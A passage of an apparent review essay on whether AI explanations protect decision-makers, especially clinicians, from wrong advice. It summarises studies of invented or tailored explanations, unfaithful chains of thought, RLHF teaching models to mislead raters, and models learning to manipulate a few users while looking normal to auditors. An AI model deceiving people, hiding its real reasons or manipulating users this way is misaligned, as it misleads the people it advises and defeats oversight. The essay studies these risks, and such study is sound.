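People who judged the same case saw the same recommendation, so the recommendations can't explain the difference. None of the three affected tasks got significantly worse on both measures, but three significant results out of eight is more than chance would normally produce.

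The target for the benign scores was an estimate of the right answer that combined people's unaided decisions with the AI's recommendation. This is more realistic than the setup in Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, where the software's inputs included whether the AI was wrong. The toxicity task left little room for improvement, because people with SHAP or LIME scores were already right more than 80% of the time. No group saw the recommendation without any scores, so part of the gain in the other tasks may have come from removing unhelpful LIME and SHAP scores.

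Afterwards, participants rated the explanations for transparency, usefulness, clarity and agreement with their own reasoning, and said how satisfied they were and how much they trusted the AI. Their ratings for both kinds of altered score were not significantly different from those for LIME or SHAP. Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't notice anything abnormal. That is plausible, but each person saw only one kind of score, so they had nothing to compare it with, and the survey had no question about whether anything looked wrong.

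The altered scores were invented. The search began from random numbers and never used the AI, so apart from the side they had to favour, the scores contained no information about how the AI reached its recommendation. The experiment therefore tests the format of an explanation, not explainers that truthfully report how a model works. A list of scores can steer people if whoever fills it in is free to make it up. A hospital that enforced an explanation-only channel by checking that the screen showed only feature scores would miss invented ones. It would have to check that the scores came from a real explainer running on the real model.

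Li and Yin also warn that records of how people respond to AI advice need protection. The software learned only from such records, and those for text bias came from just 72 people.

### Deceiving people with good explanation practice

Explanations that are friendlier than technical-looking feature scores can also be made deceptive. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) built deceptive explanations using well-known advice on explaining things to people. The advice, from Tim Miller's survey of social science, is that people like explanations to be selective, to compare the outcome with an alternative, to leave out probabilities and to sound like conversation.

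Fifty participants looked at maps showing several routes, each marked with its travel time, and picked one. An AI agent then recommended a route, and they picked again. The recommended route was typically slower, to simulate a case where a shop owner had paid to bring traffic past the shop.

Two of the agents changed people's choice of route over 43% of the time. One gave a long, entirely truthful lecture on topics such as topography and the timing of traffic lights that added no information about the routes on the map. The other compared its route only with ones that were slower still. An agent that flattered drivers on their "discerning taste" succeeded 18% of the time, and one that recited formulas about speed and distance 15% of the time. Of the 50 participants, 44 changed their minds at least once. When asked which agent they would install in their own car, 78% chose one of the two most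 persuasive.

Masters and colleagues then tested an agent that made similarly bad recommendations but gave no explicit explanation, only a table of routes ranked by speed. It changed people's choice 10.7% of the time. Ranking the routes by the one relevant fact probably helped people as much as removing the explanation did, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Some participants may also have reasonably preferred a slightly slower but more pleasant drive, especially since the trips were hypothetical.

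An explanation-only channel would rule out the flattery, which worked less than half as often as the selective comparison. The comparison is harder to rule out because it has much the same form as a counterfactual explanation, and every statement in it could be true. It was still unfaithful, since the agent's reason for picking the route was not that it beat the slower ones. A channel that allows comparisons needs a rule that fixes which alternative is shown, such as the nearest or the best one.

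### Matching the user's own reasons

An explanation can also persuade people by telling them what they already think. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested this with 167 people. Participants first made decisions without any AI, and from these the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each criterion. In the main part, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and made a final decision, 50 times over. The predictions were always genuine. The explanations mixed the AI's criteria with the participant's:

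displayed weights = *α* × user's weights + (1 − *α*) × AI's weights

The explanation describes the AI at *α* = 0 and the user at *α* = 1. Each participant saw ten cases at each of five levels of *α*, in random order, and didn't know that the explanations were being adjusted.

Suppose an AI predicts someone's income by giving education a weight of 0.6 and working hours a weight of 0.1. A participant gives education 0.1 and working hours 0.7. At *α* = 0.75, the explanation would give education a weight of about 0.23 and working hours 0.55. This would make it seem to the participant that the AI relied most on working hours, as she did, although it hardly used them.

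The effect depended on the task.

- When participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, they agreed with the AI significantly more often at *α* = 0.75 and above than with unadjusted explanations.
- When they predicted whether someone would want a second date, agreement rose at the same levels and also at *α* = 0.25. The researchers don't list an increase at 0.5, so the result at 0.25 may be a fluke.
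- When they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, agreement didn't change significantly, but trust and satisfaction rose, most clearly at *α* = 0.75 and above.

Li and Yin made judgements about reoffending less fair, so we can't conclude that people are more careful when the stakes are high. Their software searched for whatever scores would move people, and for some defendants it tried to lower agreement with the AI. Matching the user's criteria is a much less targeted method. Even if greater trust doesn't change today's decision, it might make people less careful later, and 50 cases in one sitting are unlikely to reveal that.

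Agreement is also the only decision measure that Yang and colleagues report, so we can't tell whether people followed more good advice or more bad advice. There is reason to expect some of both, because at *α* = 1 the explanation reveals nothing about the AI beyond its prediction. It repeats the user's own criteria to her as if a second judge had arrived at them independently, so she may count them twice.

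According to the abstract, matching also made participants "more uniformly susceptible". Differences among clinicians help protect a hospital against bad recommendations, because a reason that convinces one clinician may not convince another. Tailoring explanations to each clinician could weaken that protection.

At the end, the researchers revealed the adjustment and asked participants what they thought of it. For high-stakes decisions, 71.8% disagreed with adjusting explanations like this, 95.2% said disclosure was necessary, and 64.7% said it should be mandatory. Participants were more willing to accept the adjustment for subjective decisions such as dating, but still wanted to be told. Yang and colleagues conclude that acceptance doesn't justify concealment. The experiment can't show whether disclosure would weaken the effect, because participants learned about the adjustment only after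 deciding.

### Greying out irrelevant words

Tailoring explanations to people can also help them catch mistakes. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge, with an AI's help, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They had trained the AI on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it was right 85.2% of the time. The explanation method LIME highlighted the ten words that most influenced each prediction, in blue for positive and red for negative. Some of these words, such as "this" and "to", have no bearing on whether a reviewer liked a film.

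The researchers asked people which highlighted words mattered and trained a simple model to predict their opinions of new words. Words that the model predicted people would find irrelevant turned grey but stayed on the screen. The method therefore selected words for relevance and did not reward agreement.

In the second of two experiments, with 161 people in four groups, the opinions came from participants in the first experiment. The AI was deliberately wrong about half the reviews. When each person judged a random set of reviews, the results were:

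| | Ordinary highlights | Selective highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions correct | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement with the AI overall | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |

All three differences are statistically significant. Since half the predictions were right, the results also imply that people agreed with right predictions 93.6% of the time with ordinary highlights and 95.1% with selective ones. Selective highlights therefore led people to reject more bad advice without rejecting more good advice. A designer should want this result, but an agreement reward would have scored it as a failure.

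Two other groups in the same experiment judged a fixed set of 20 reviews, and selective highlights gave no significant benefit there. The first experiment, with 118 people, used the same 20 reviews and found no significant benefit either. Lai and colleagues treat that set as unrepresentative because mistakes on it were concentrated in two reviews. That seems fair, but the evidence for the improvement is then a single comparison between two groups of about 40 people.

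Selective highlights seem to have worked because people know more than the AI about which words express an opinion. When the AI was wrong, 35.9% of the ordinary highlights pointed to the right answer, compared with 43.5% after greying. The reader gets a better summary of the review but sees less clearly why the AI went wrong. Lai and colleagues recognise a "fundamental tension" between selective and faithful explanations. Where faithfulness is critical, they suggest leaving the original explanation intact and adding a second kind of highlight to the parts that people consider relevant.

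The method also depends on who supplies the opinions. In the first experiment, participants who had to list relevant words themselves came up with 11 on average. Nearly all of the most common ones were positive, and the software ended up greying out "best" and "like". Participants who only had to criticise the AI's highlights supplied about 52. The researchers suggest consulting experts in the field, which would be a minimum for a medical system. Even experts might grey out an unfamiliar sign that the model had correctly learned to use.

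People shown selective highlights consistently felt that they understood the AI better, even those judging the fixed set, whose decisions didn't improve. Yang and colleagues also found that trust rose in the reoffending task. Together, these results are a good reason not to judge explanations by how people rate them.

### Steering by selection and emphasis

Lai and colleagues selected what people would consider relevant, whereas two share-trading systems, X-Selector and the gesturing robot, selected or stressed explanations to bring people's trades closer to an AI's. Fukuchi and Yamada, who developed both systems, defend this as libertarian paternalism, which means guiding people towards better choices while leaving them free to refuse.

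X-Selector could vary how strongly it influenced people. To get someone to buy a moderate number of shares, it might show a single heat map supporting a price rise and none of the sentences. It relied on a fairly rough model of its users, and the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with what people did. Before testing it, Fukuchi and Yamada tried simpler displays. When the forecasts were good, people traded better if they saw only the explanations for the most likely forecast than if they saw all nine. When the forecasts were no better than chance, seeing all nine worked better, and either display worked better than showing the forecast alone. So explanations offered some protection against bad forecasts, and hiding the ones for less likely forecasts removed part of that protection.

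In *Dynamic Explanation Emphasis in Human-XAI Interaction with Communication Robot*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) gave each participant a million imaginary yen and 45 days of trading. A robot read out sentences supporting each of the three possible forecasts and decided only which to stress. The last two rows of the table show the steering method. A trained AI chose the target trade in the first of these rows, and software that knew the next day's price chose it in the second.

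| What the robot stressed | People | Average profit in yen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 7,900 |
| Explanations for the likeliest forecast | 37, without one outlier | 8,700 |
| Random choice, weighted by the forecast's probabilities | 88 | 15,200 |
| Whatever would steer people to a trained AI's trade | 51 | 11,400 |
| Whatever would steer people to the ideal trade | 53 | 26,300 |

Fukuchi and Yamada's claim that the last row proves their concept is too strong, because individual profits varied widely, with standard deviations of about 28,000 to 43,000 yen. In a rough test on the published figures, profits with random emphasis didn't differ significantly from profits with either kind of steering. The trained AI would have made 90,000 yen trading alone, so the people it advised didn't benefit from most of its skill.

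One problem was that some participants did the opposite of what the robot was pushing them to do. When someone's holdings were far from the target, the robot tended to stress the same point day after day. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that people felt it was trying to steer them and lost trust in it when its advice cost them money. They propose that the AI push less hard when it is less confident.

Following the AI more closely didn't always earn people more, either. In their later analysis of the same 51 people, Fukuchi and Yamada found that a group of 10 who traded little and followed the AI only loosely earned more than a group of 14 who followed it more closely but were slow to react when it sold. The researchers take this variety in behaviour as evidence that people kept their freedom of choice, and it does show that the robot compelled nobody. But freedom to refuse protects people only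 if they refuse at the right times, and those who traded against the robot were mostly rejecting good advice.

A robot that stressed explanations at random also produced fewer large losses and fewer large profits than one that stressed nothing. That is probably a good trade-off for beginners, but a hospital might lose something if the emphasis mostly affected its best clinicians.

### What each study optimised

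Some of these studies used software to search for persuasive explanations, while in others the researchers designed or varied the explanations themselves. The studies also differ in which part of the explanation changed and how much information about the model it still contained.

| Study | What changed | Intended result | Did the explanation still describe the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yin | Content | Biased decisions, or accurate ones | No |
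| Masters and colleagues | Content | A slower route | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Fit to the user | None; the researchers varied it to measure the effect | Less and less as *α* rose |
| Lai and colleagues | Choice | Highlights that people find relevant | As far as LIME does, with parts faded |
| Fukuchi and Yamada, X-Selector | Choice | The AI's trade | The heat maps did, but not the sentences |
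| Fukuchi and Yamada, robot | Emphasis | The AI's trade | No; a separate model wrote the sentences |

The clearest evidence of harm comes from invented content, which a properly enforced explanation-only channel would forbid. Mixing the user's own criteria into an explanation would also break the rule, because the explanation would no longer describe the model's reasoning. But a company might introduce this practice as a way to make explanations easier to understand, and a clinician would be unable to detect it.

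Two studies come closest to a real explanation-only channel, each in a different way. Lai and colleagues used genuine output from an explainer but selected it for relevance, and people became better at rejecting bad advice. X-Selector chose explanations to steer users toward the AI's preferred decision, as a system rewarded for agreement would, though most of the explanations came from a separate language model. Its users did poorly when the forecasts were bad, which suggests that selecting for agreement is risky, but the experiment was small.

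A direct test would select genuine explainer output to win agreement, then count separately how often people accepted wrong advice and right advice. Ardent's user study selected explanations this way but reported only overall accuracy.

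## Does the safeguard hold when a language model writes the explanation?

Ardent's explainers calculate scores or look up similar images. A language model can explain a recommendation in ordinary sentences, which most people find easier to read than a list of scores. But it can also write a reasonable-sounding explanation that doesn't describe the model that made the recommendation.

If a model recommends antibiotics because of the ward that sent the blood sample, feature attribution should reveal this. But a language model explaining the recommendation might write that the patient's white cell count is high, that she has had a fever for two days, and that guidelines favour early treatment. All of this could be true without having influenced the recommendation.

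### What free text adds

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, list four things a writer of explanations can vary: the type of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the layout. Unlike a list of feature scores, a text defending an investment can, for example, cite a journal article, apply a formula, or tell the client that she is absolutely right to ask.

Fan and colleagues worry about an attacker who controls only the explanation. The attacker might tamper with the language model's instructions or rewrite its text before it reaches the screen. The recommendations stay the same, so a hospital that tested only their accuracy would find nothing wrong.

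A language model's explanation can differ from its actual reasons even without an attacker. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to predict whether a student would pass a class and then to explain why. Language models write in sequence, so the explanation came after the prediction and can't have produced it. At best it describes considerations that influenced the prediction, and at worst it defends an answer the model reached in some other way.

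A paragraph from a language model belongs in an explanation-only channel if it is faithful, but that is hard to judge from reading it.

### Does the stated reasoning match the model's reasons?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is more promising than an explanation written afterwards, because it can influence the answer.

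Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what changed its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking argument is not a sign of faithfulness.

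Contradictory answers can reveal the same problem without a planted hint. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether one thing was bigger than another and then, separately, asked the reverse. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of the question pairs for GPT-4o mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same Claude model did very well on this test and poorly on the one with planted hints, so a hospital can't judge from a single figure how faithful a model's explanations will be. Newer models may also behave differently.

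An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If the clinician had overlooked the patient's fever, a paragraph that mentions it gives her a reason to reconsider, even if the model's recommendation didn't depend on it. But she shouldn't be impressed by the paragraph just because it is convincing. If the language model could have written an equally convincing one for sending the patient home, she learns nothing from its writing this one except which answer it was defending.

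### Trust in wrong answers

Fan and colleagues tested how well people could tell explanations for right answers from explanations for wrong ones. They took questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam-style questions, and had a language model defend an answer they had chosen. Each of 205 participants saw 40 questions, of which the AI answered ten correctly and thirty wrongly. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and picked the main reason for their rating.

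People relied on the explanation about 65% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. In these cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = .253). When people relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The first comparison makes people look more gullible than they were. People who recognise a mistake often say they relied on their own knowledge, so the ratings based on explanations leave out many of the mistakes they caught. Across all their ratings, participants showed a limited ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, trusting the right ones more by 0.37 points (*p* < .001).

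How much depended on the subject.

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

In medicine and business, participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones. A layperson can check a step in a mathematical argument much more easily than a claim about a drug. On easy questions, participants trusted wrong answers 1.3 points less than right ones, but on hard questions they trusted them slightly more. Explanations therefore seemed to protect people least on the questions where they most needed help.

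Fan and colleagues also conclude that wrong answers are most persuasive when the explanation reads like an expert's, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. The evidence is stronger for citations and statistics than for tone. The study compared 126 combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, with roughly 50 ratings of wrong answers for each, so some combinations would have scored far above the rest by luck. Citations or statistics appear in four of the ten most persuasive combinations and none of the ten least persuasive, while a neutral tone appears in six of the top ten and six of the bottom ten. Flattery and emotional language were generally less persuasive than neutral language, so a rule that banned only obvious rhetoric would still allow the more persuasive style.

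Participants with less formal education and those under 25 distinguished least between right and wrong answers. But none of the participants was recruited as a trained professional, and trust was self-reported, so someone could rate an answer 5 out of 7 and still decide against it. Every answer also came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted wrong answers less without one.

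### Decisions with and without explanations

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, did include people who saw no explanation. They asked 589 people to rate 20 trivia statements or news headlines from "definitely false" to "definitely true", then showed them feedback from an AI and let them change their ratings. Some people got only a verdict of true or false, while others got an explanation. Everyone received both honest and deceptive feedback.

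Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than wrong verdicts alone did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations, which may be partly because honest feedback often confirms what people already think, leaving less room for their beliefs to change. Danry and colleagues found that a tendency to think reflectively didn't necessarily protect people. Participants did find an explanation less credible if its reasons didn't support its conclusion, but this offers limited protection because a logical argument can start from a false premise.

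Those explanations were meant to deceive, whereas Marusich and colleagues tested explanations that argued for the AI's genuine predictions. They randomly assigned 320 people to predict either students' results or whether people earned more than a certain income. One group saw only the AI's prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The researchers expected persuasive explanations to make decisions less accurate.

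Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (*p* = .03). There was weaker evidence of the same effect for the persuasive explanation. The extremely persuasive explanation made people slower to decide and seems to have discouraged them from following the AI.

More agreement with a fairly accurate AI should normally improve accuracy. It didn't here because, according to Marusich and colleagues, people's reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as their reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. They made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs a separate test. A reward based on agreement would not detect this pattern.

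A field experiment suggests that experienced people can respond in the same way. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington had 228 evaluators screen real proposals submitted to a competition for projects with social benefits. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendations, and some saw the same recommendations with written explanations.

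According to Wright, the recommendations alone improved decisions. Adding explanations made evaluators follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions. Evaluators became especially likely to follow recommendations to reject proposals, including some proposals that an independent expert panel thought should go forward. The researchers believe that evaluators read the explanation instead of checking the proposal themselves. The panel's judgement is a reasonable standard, although it can't be used to determine which projects would have succeeded.

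### Longer explanations

*The Explanation Makes Sense* (Qile Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) compared short explanations with longer ones. In the study, 124 people judged whether news articles leaned left, right or neither. Each person labelled three articles, saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation, and labelled them again. Half the participants got a one-sentence explanation, and the other half got three points.

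People changed 19.89% of their labels after detailed explanations and 7.53% after brief ones. Among those who had first disagreed with the AI, 42% switched to its label after detailed explanations and 15% after brief ones. One participant wrote, "Now that I see its perspective, the reasoning makes sense."

Political leaning is partly a matter of opinion, so it has no definitive right answer. Wang and colleagues used a published rating of each article's publisher as their reference, and we can count from their results how many changes brought people closer to that rating.

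| Change of label | Brief explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| To the reference label | 5 | 14 |
| Away from the reference label | 5 | 14 |
| Between two other labels | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 14 | 37 |

The longer explanations led to nearly three times as many changes but brought people no closer to the reference overall. The AI matched the reference on about half the articles, so following it moved people toward the reference about as much as away from it. Their confidence also rose by nearly the same amount whether or not the AI matched the reference.

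The comparison is imperfect because the researchers generated the two kinds of explanation separately, and GPT-4o gave 8 of the 60 articles a different label the second time. Leaving out those articles barely changed the result. But there were only 51 changes in total, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Also, nobody saw a label without an explanation. The longer text may have persuaded people because of its content, or simply because they spent more effort on it.

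A safeguard that limits AI systems to explanations therefore also needs to control their length. A language model that learns from whether people agree with it could learn to write more, even if the extra text doesn't help them judge whether the model is right.

### Arguments fitted to the person

A language model can also adapt its case to each reader. Yang and colleagues did something similar by changing an explanation's criteria to match the user's own. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) kept the evidence fixed and changed how the AI related it to the person's life.

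The researchers asked 240 people with stock market experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but anonymous, and the researchers chose them so that any order would be defensible. After discussing their ranking with an AI based on GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking of its own, participants ranked the companies again.

The researchers had assigned the AI's ranking in advance, rotating through the six possible orders, and told the AI to present it as its own judgement. When the AI ranked one company above another, that was therefore no evidence that the company was a better investment. Participants didn't know this until the end.

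For half the participants, the AI tied every argument to something about them, such as their job, age, income or values. It might tell someone who valued security that they would "rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". The researchers separately varied whether the AI matched its speaking style to the participant's personality.

| | Arguments not tailored | Arguments tailored |
|---|---|---|
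| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Noticed the tailoring (1 to 7) | 3.39 | 5.57 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |

People who received tailored arguments also moved further towards the AI's ranking, even though they noticed the tailoring and felt its influence. They didn't trust the AI any more or less, so asking users whether they trust a system would not have revealed this influence. The same was true of the altered feature scores that Li and Yin tested. Matching the AI's manner to the participant's personality had no clear effect on decisions.

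People who disagreed most with the AI at the start were less likely to think it was right, yet they moved further towards its position. This is partly because they had more room to move, but it still shows that people can doubt advice without resisting it.

These results have limits. Nobody invested any money. Tailoring changed how people ranked the companies but not how likely they said they were to invest in each one. And since any ranking was defensible, Rahman and colleagues can't say that people who changed their minds made worse decisions. A tailored argument might have reminded someone close to retirement of a risk that did matter more to them.

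On Susser and colleagues' account, influence is manipulation only if it is hidden. The tailoring was fairly obvious, but the assigned ranking was hidden, and knowing about the ranking would have given participants a much better reason to discount the advice. An explanation-only channel would catch the tailoring whether or not it was hidden, because a sentence about the user's income doesn't explain how the AI arrived at a ranking unless the AI used that income. A check that only compared the AI's factual claims with the company data would probably miss the tailoring, because the AI used the same data with everyone.

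### Training for approval or persuasion

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote instructions for a language model and did not train it on people's responses. Such training adds a risk, because a model can learn persuasive methods that nobody asked for.

Developers often train language models on human ratings, which makes answers people approve of more likely. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this kind of training with raters who had limited time. The training made people approve of the model's answers more often but did not make the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and about 18 points on programming tasks. On the text questions, the model had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence.

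This resembles an agreement reward, but Ardent can only reorder explanations that already exist, while a language model can write new ones.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative answers. Even when only 2% of users did so, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. An auditor who tried the system as an ordinary user would see nothing wrong. Because the users were simulated by other language models, the experiment doesn't show how often real people would give such feedback.

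The largest study used real people but concerned political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to one of 19 language models about political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with information. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

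That is a problem for a safeguard based on explanations, because explanations are supposed to provide facts and evidence. A system limited to giving reasons could still use the most persuasive method in the study, and pushing it to persuade might make its reasons less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation mattered much less than training and instructions, which seems to conflict with Rahman and colleagues' result. The tasks may explain the difference, because a person's age and income bear directly on which investment suits them but less directly on whether a policy is a good idea. Rahman and colleagues also cite other work by Hackenburg's group, where changes in political attitudes didn't necessarily go with changes in political action. Results about opinions may therefore be a poor guide to what a clinician would prescribe.

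### When written explanations help

Persuasive text can also correct people. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), which found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months. Hints from the model that Shu and colleagues trained with a correctness reward also helped people. The effect of persuasive text therefore depends greatly on whether the system is arguing for something true.

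People may also judge arguments better when they hear both sides. Fan and colleagues cite work by Khan and colleagues in which people could identify errors when two language models debated, even on questions beyond their expertise. A decision-support system that argues only for its own recommendation doesn't give the clinician the opposing argument.

Using a language model only to put an ordinary explainer's feature scores into sentences would come closer to the original channel. Marusich and colleagues describe one such system, Explingo (Zytek and colleagues, 2024), in which one language model writes up SHAP scores and a second grades the result for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. With this approach, an auditor can check the text against the scores. If the ward has the highest score and the paragraph discusses only the patient's fever, the paragraph is wrong.

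*Tell Me a Story!* (Martens and colleagues, 2025) tested the benefits of such write-ups. According to Marusich and colleagues, ordinary users found the write-ups more convincing than the bare SHAP output 93% of the time. The write-ups also greatly improved people's understanding of how the model reasoned without affecting whether they agreed with it, which is a good result for explanations meant to inform people.

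The text can still be only as accurate as the scores, which may misdescribe the model. The language model also has some freedom over which scores to mention first and how strongly to word them. A hospital could limit that freedom with a fixed template that reports the highest scores in order, including those that count against the recommendation. The text would be duller to read, but a system rewarded for agreement would have much less room to sway the reader.

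## Do explanations protect clinicians and patients from wrong advice?

An explanation protects a clinician from wrong advice if it makes her more likely to reject it. Researchers can test this by giving two groups of clinicians the same wrong advice, explaining it to only one group, and comparing how often each group follows it. Many medical studies don't make this comparison. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit, but the researchers used only cases where the advice was correct.

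### Biased models with obvious explanations

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomised test of this kind and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed the first two patients without help, the next six with an AI's ratings, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

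Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model. Others came from models that the researchers had trained to be biased, such as one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Without any AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time.

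| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points | 77.4% |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points | 63.9% |

Explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost with the biased models, and this difference was not statistically significant. Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. The clinician deciding about antibiotics would make this mistake if she diagnosed a viral infection as bacterial.

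The result is a serious problem for the reasoning behind Ardent. Chan and colleagues hoped that a model with bad grounds for its advice would produce explanations that looked foolish, and the explanations in this study should have looked foolish. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the study, Malcom and Smith report that the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Bone density is no reason to diagnose pneumonia. Jabbour says her team considered such explanations obvious and expected participants who saw them to stop relying on the model.

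Nobody had selected these heat maps to win agreement, and they pointed to real flaws in the models. They still failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice, perhaps because clinicians had to interpret them. A bright patch over a bone could mean that the model relied on bone density, but a clinician might take it for an imprecise highlight of the lung behind it. A sentence saying that the model relied on the patient's bones might have worked better.

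The study took place online, and the participants were younger than average and weren't treating patients. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of how often people followed the biased ratings. But the comparison is close to the test that an explanation-only channel needs to pass.

### Radiologists and written reasoning

Later studies have mostly found that the AI's prediction helps more than the explanation does. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw maps of the areas that influenced the predictions. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant.

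Written reasoning has produced better results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. A control group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

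Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 support a narrower conclusion.

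| GPT-4's output | Diagnosis and explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis and explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five (first item) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists matched the diagnosis about 30% of the time whether they saw step-by-step reasoning or a single diagnosis, so the reasoning gave no visible extra protection. It did much better than the list of five only because radiologists who saw the list matched its wrong suggestions so often. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options make a list seem complete, so radiologists stop looking for alternatives.

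Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The benefit persisted when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, but not when they analysed only the cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong. Radiologists accepted a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the reasoning contained mistakes, so they don't seem to have checked the reasoning closely.

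These percentages depend on few cases, since GPT-4 misdiagnosed only four of the 20 patients when it gave step-by-step reasoning and five when it gave a single diagnosis. The radiologists also didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so some who gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 may have reached it on their own.

There is also some evidence that explanations can help when the AI is wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025), people without medical training read radiology reports. When both they and the AI were initially wrong, seeing the explanation for the AI's prediction moved them towards the right answer. An explanation can therefore make someone reconsider a case, as its designers hope. It is hard to know how often this happens in a hospital, where readers are experts and in more of a hurry.

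### The public and physicians

Whether an explanation helps someone catch a mistake may depend on how well they know the subject. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) tested both members of the public and primary care physicians.

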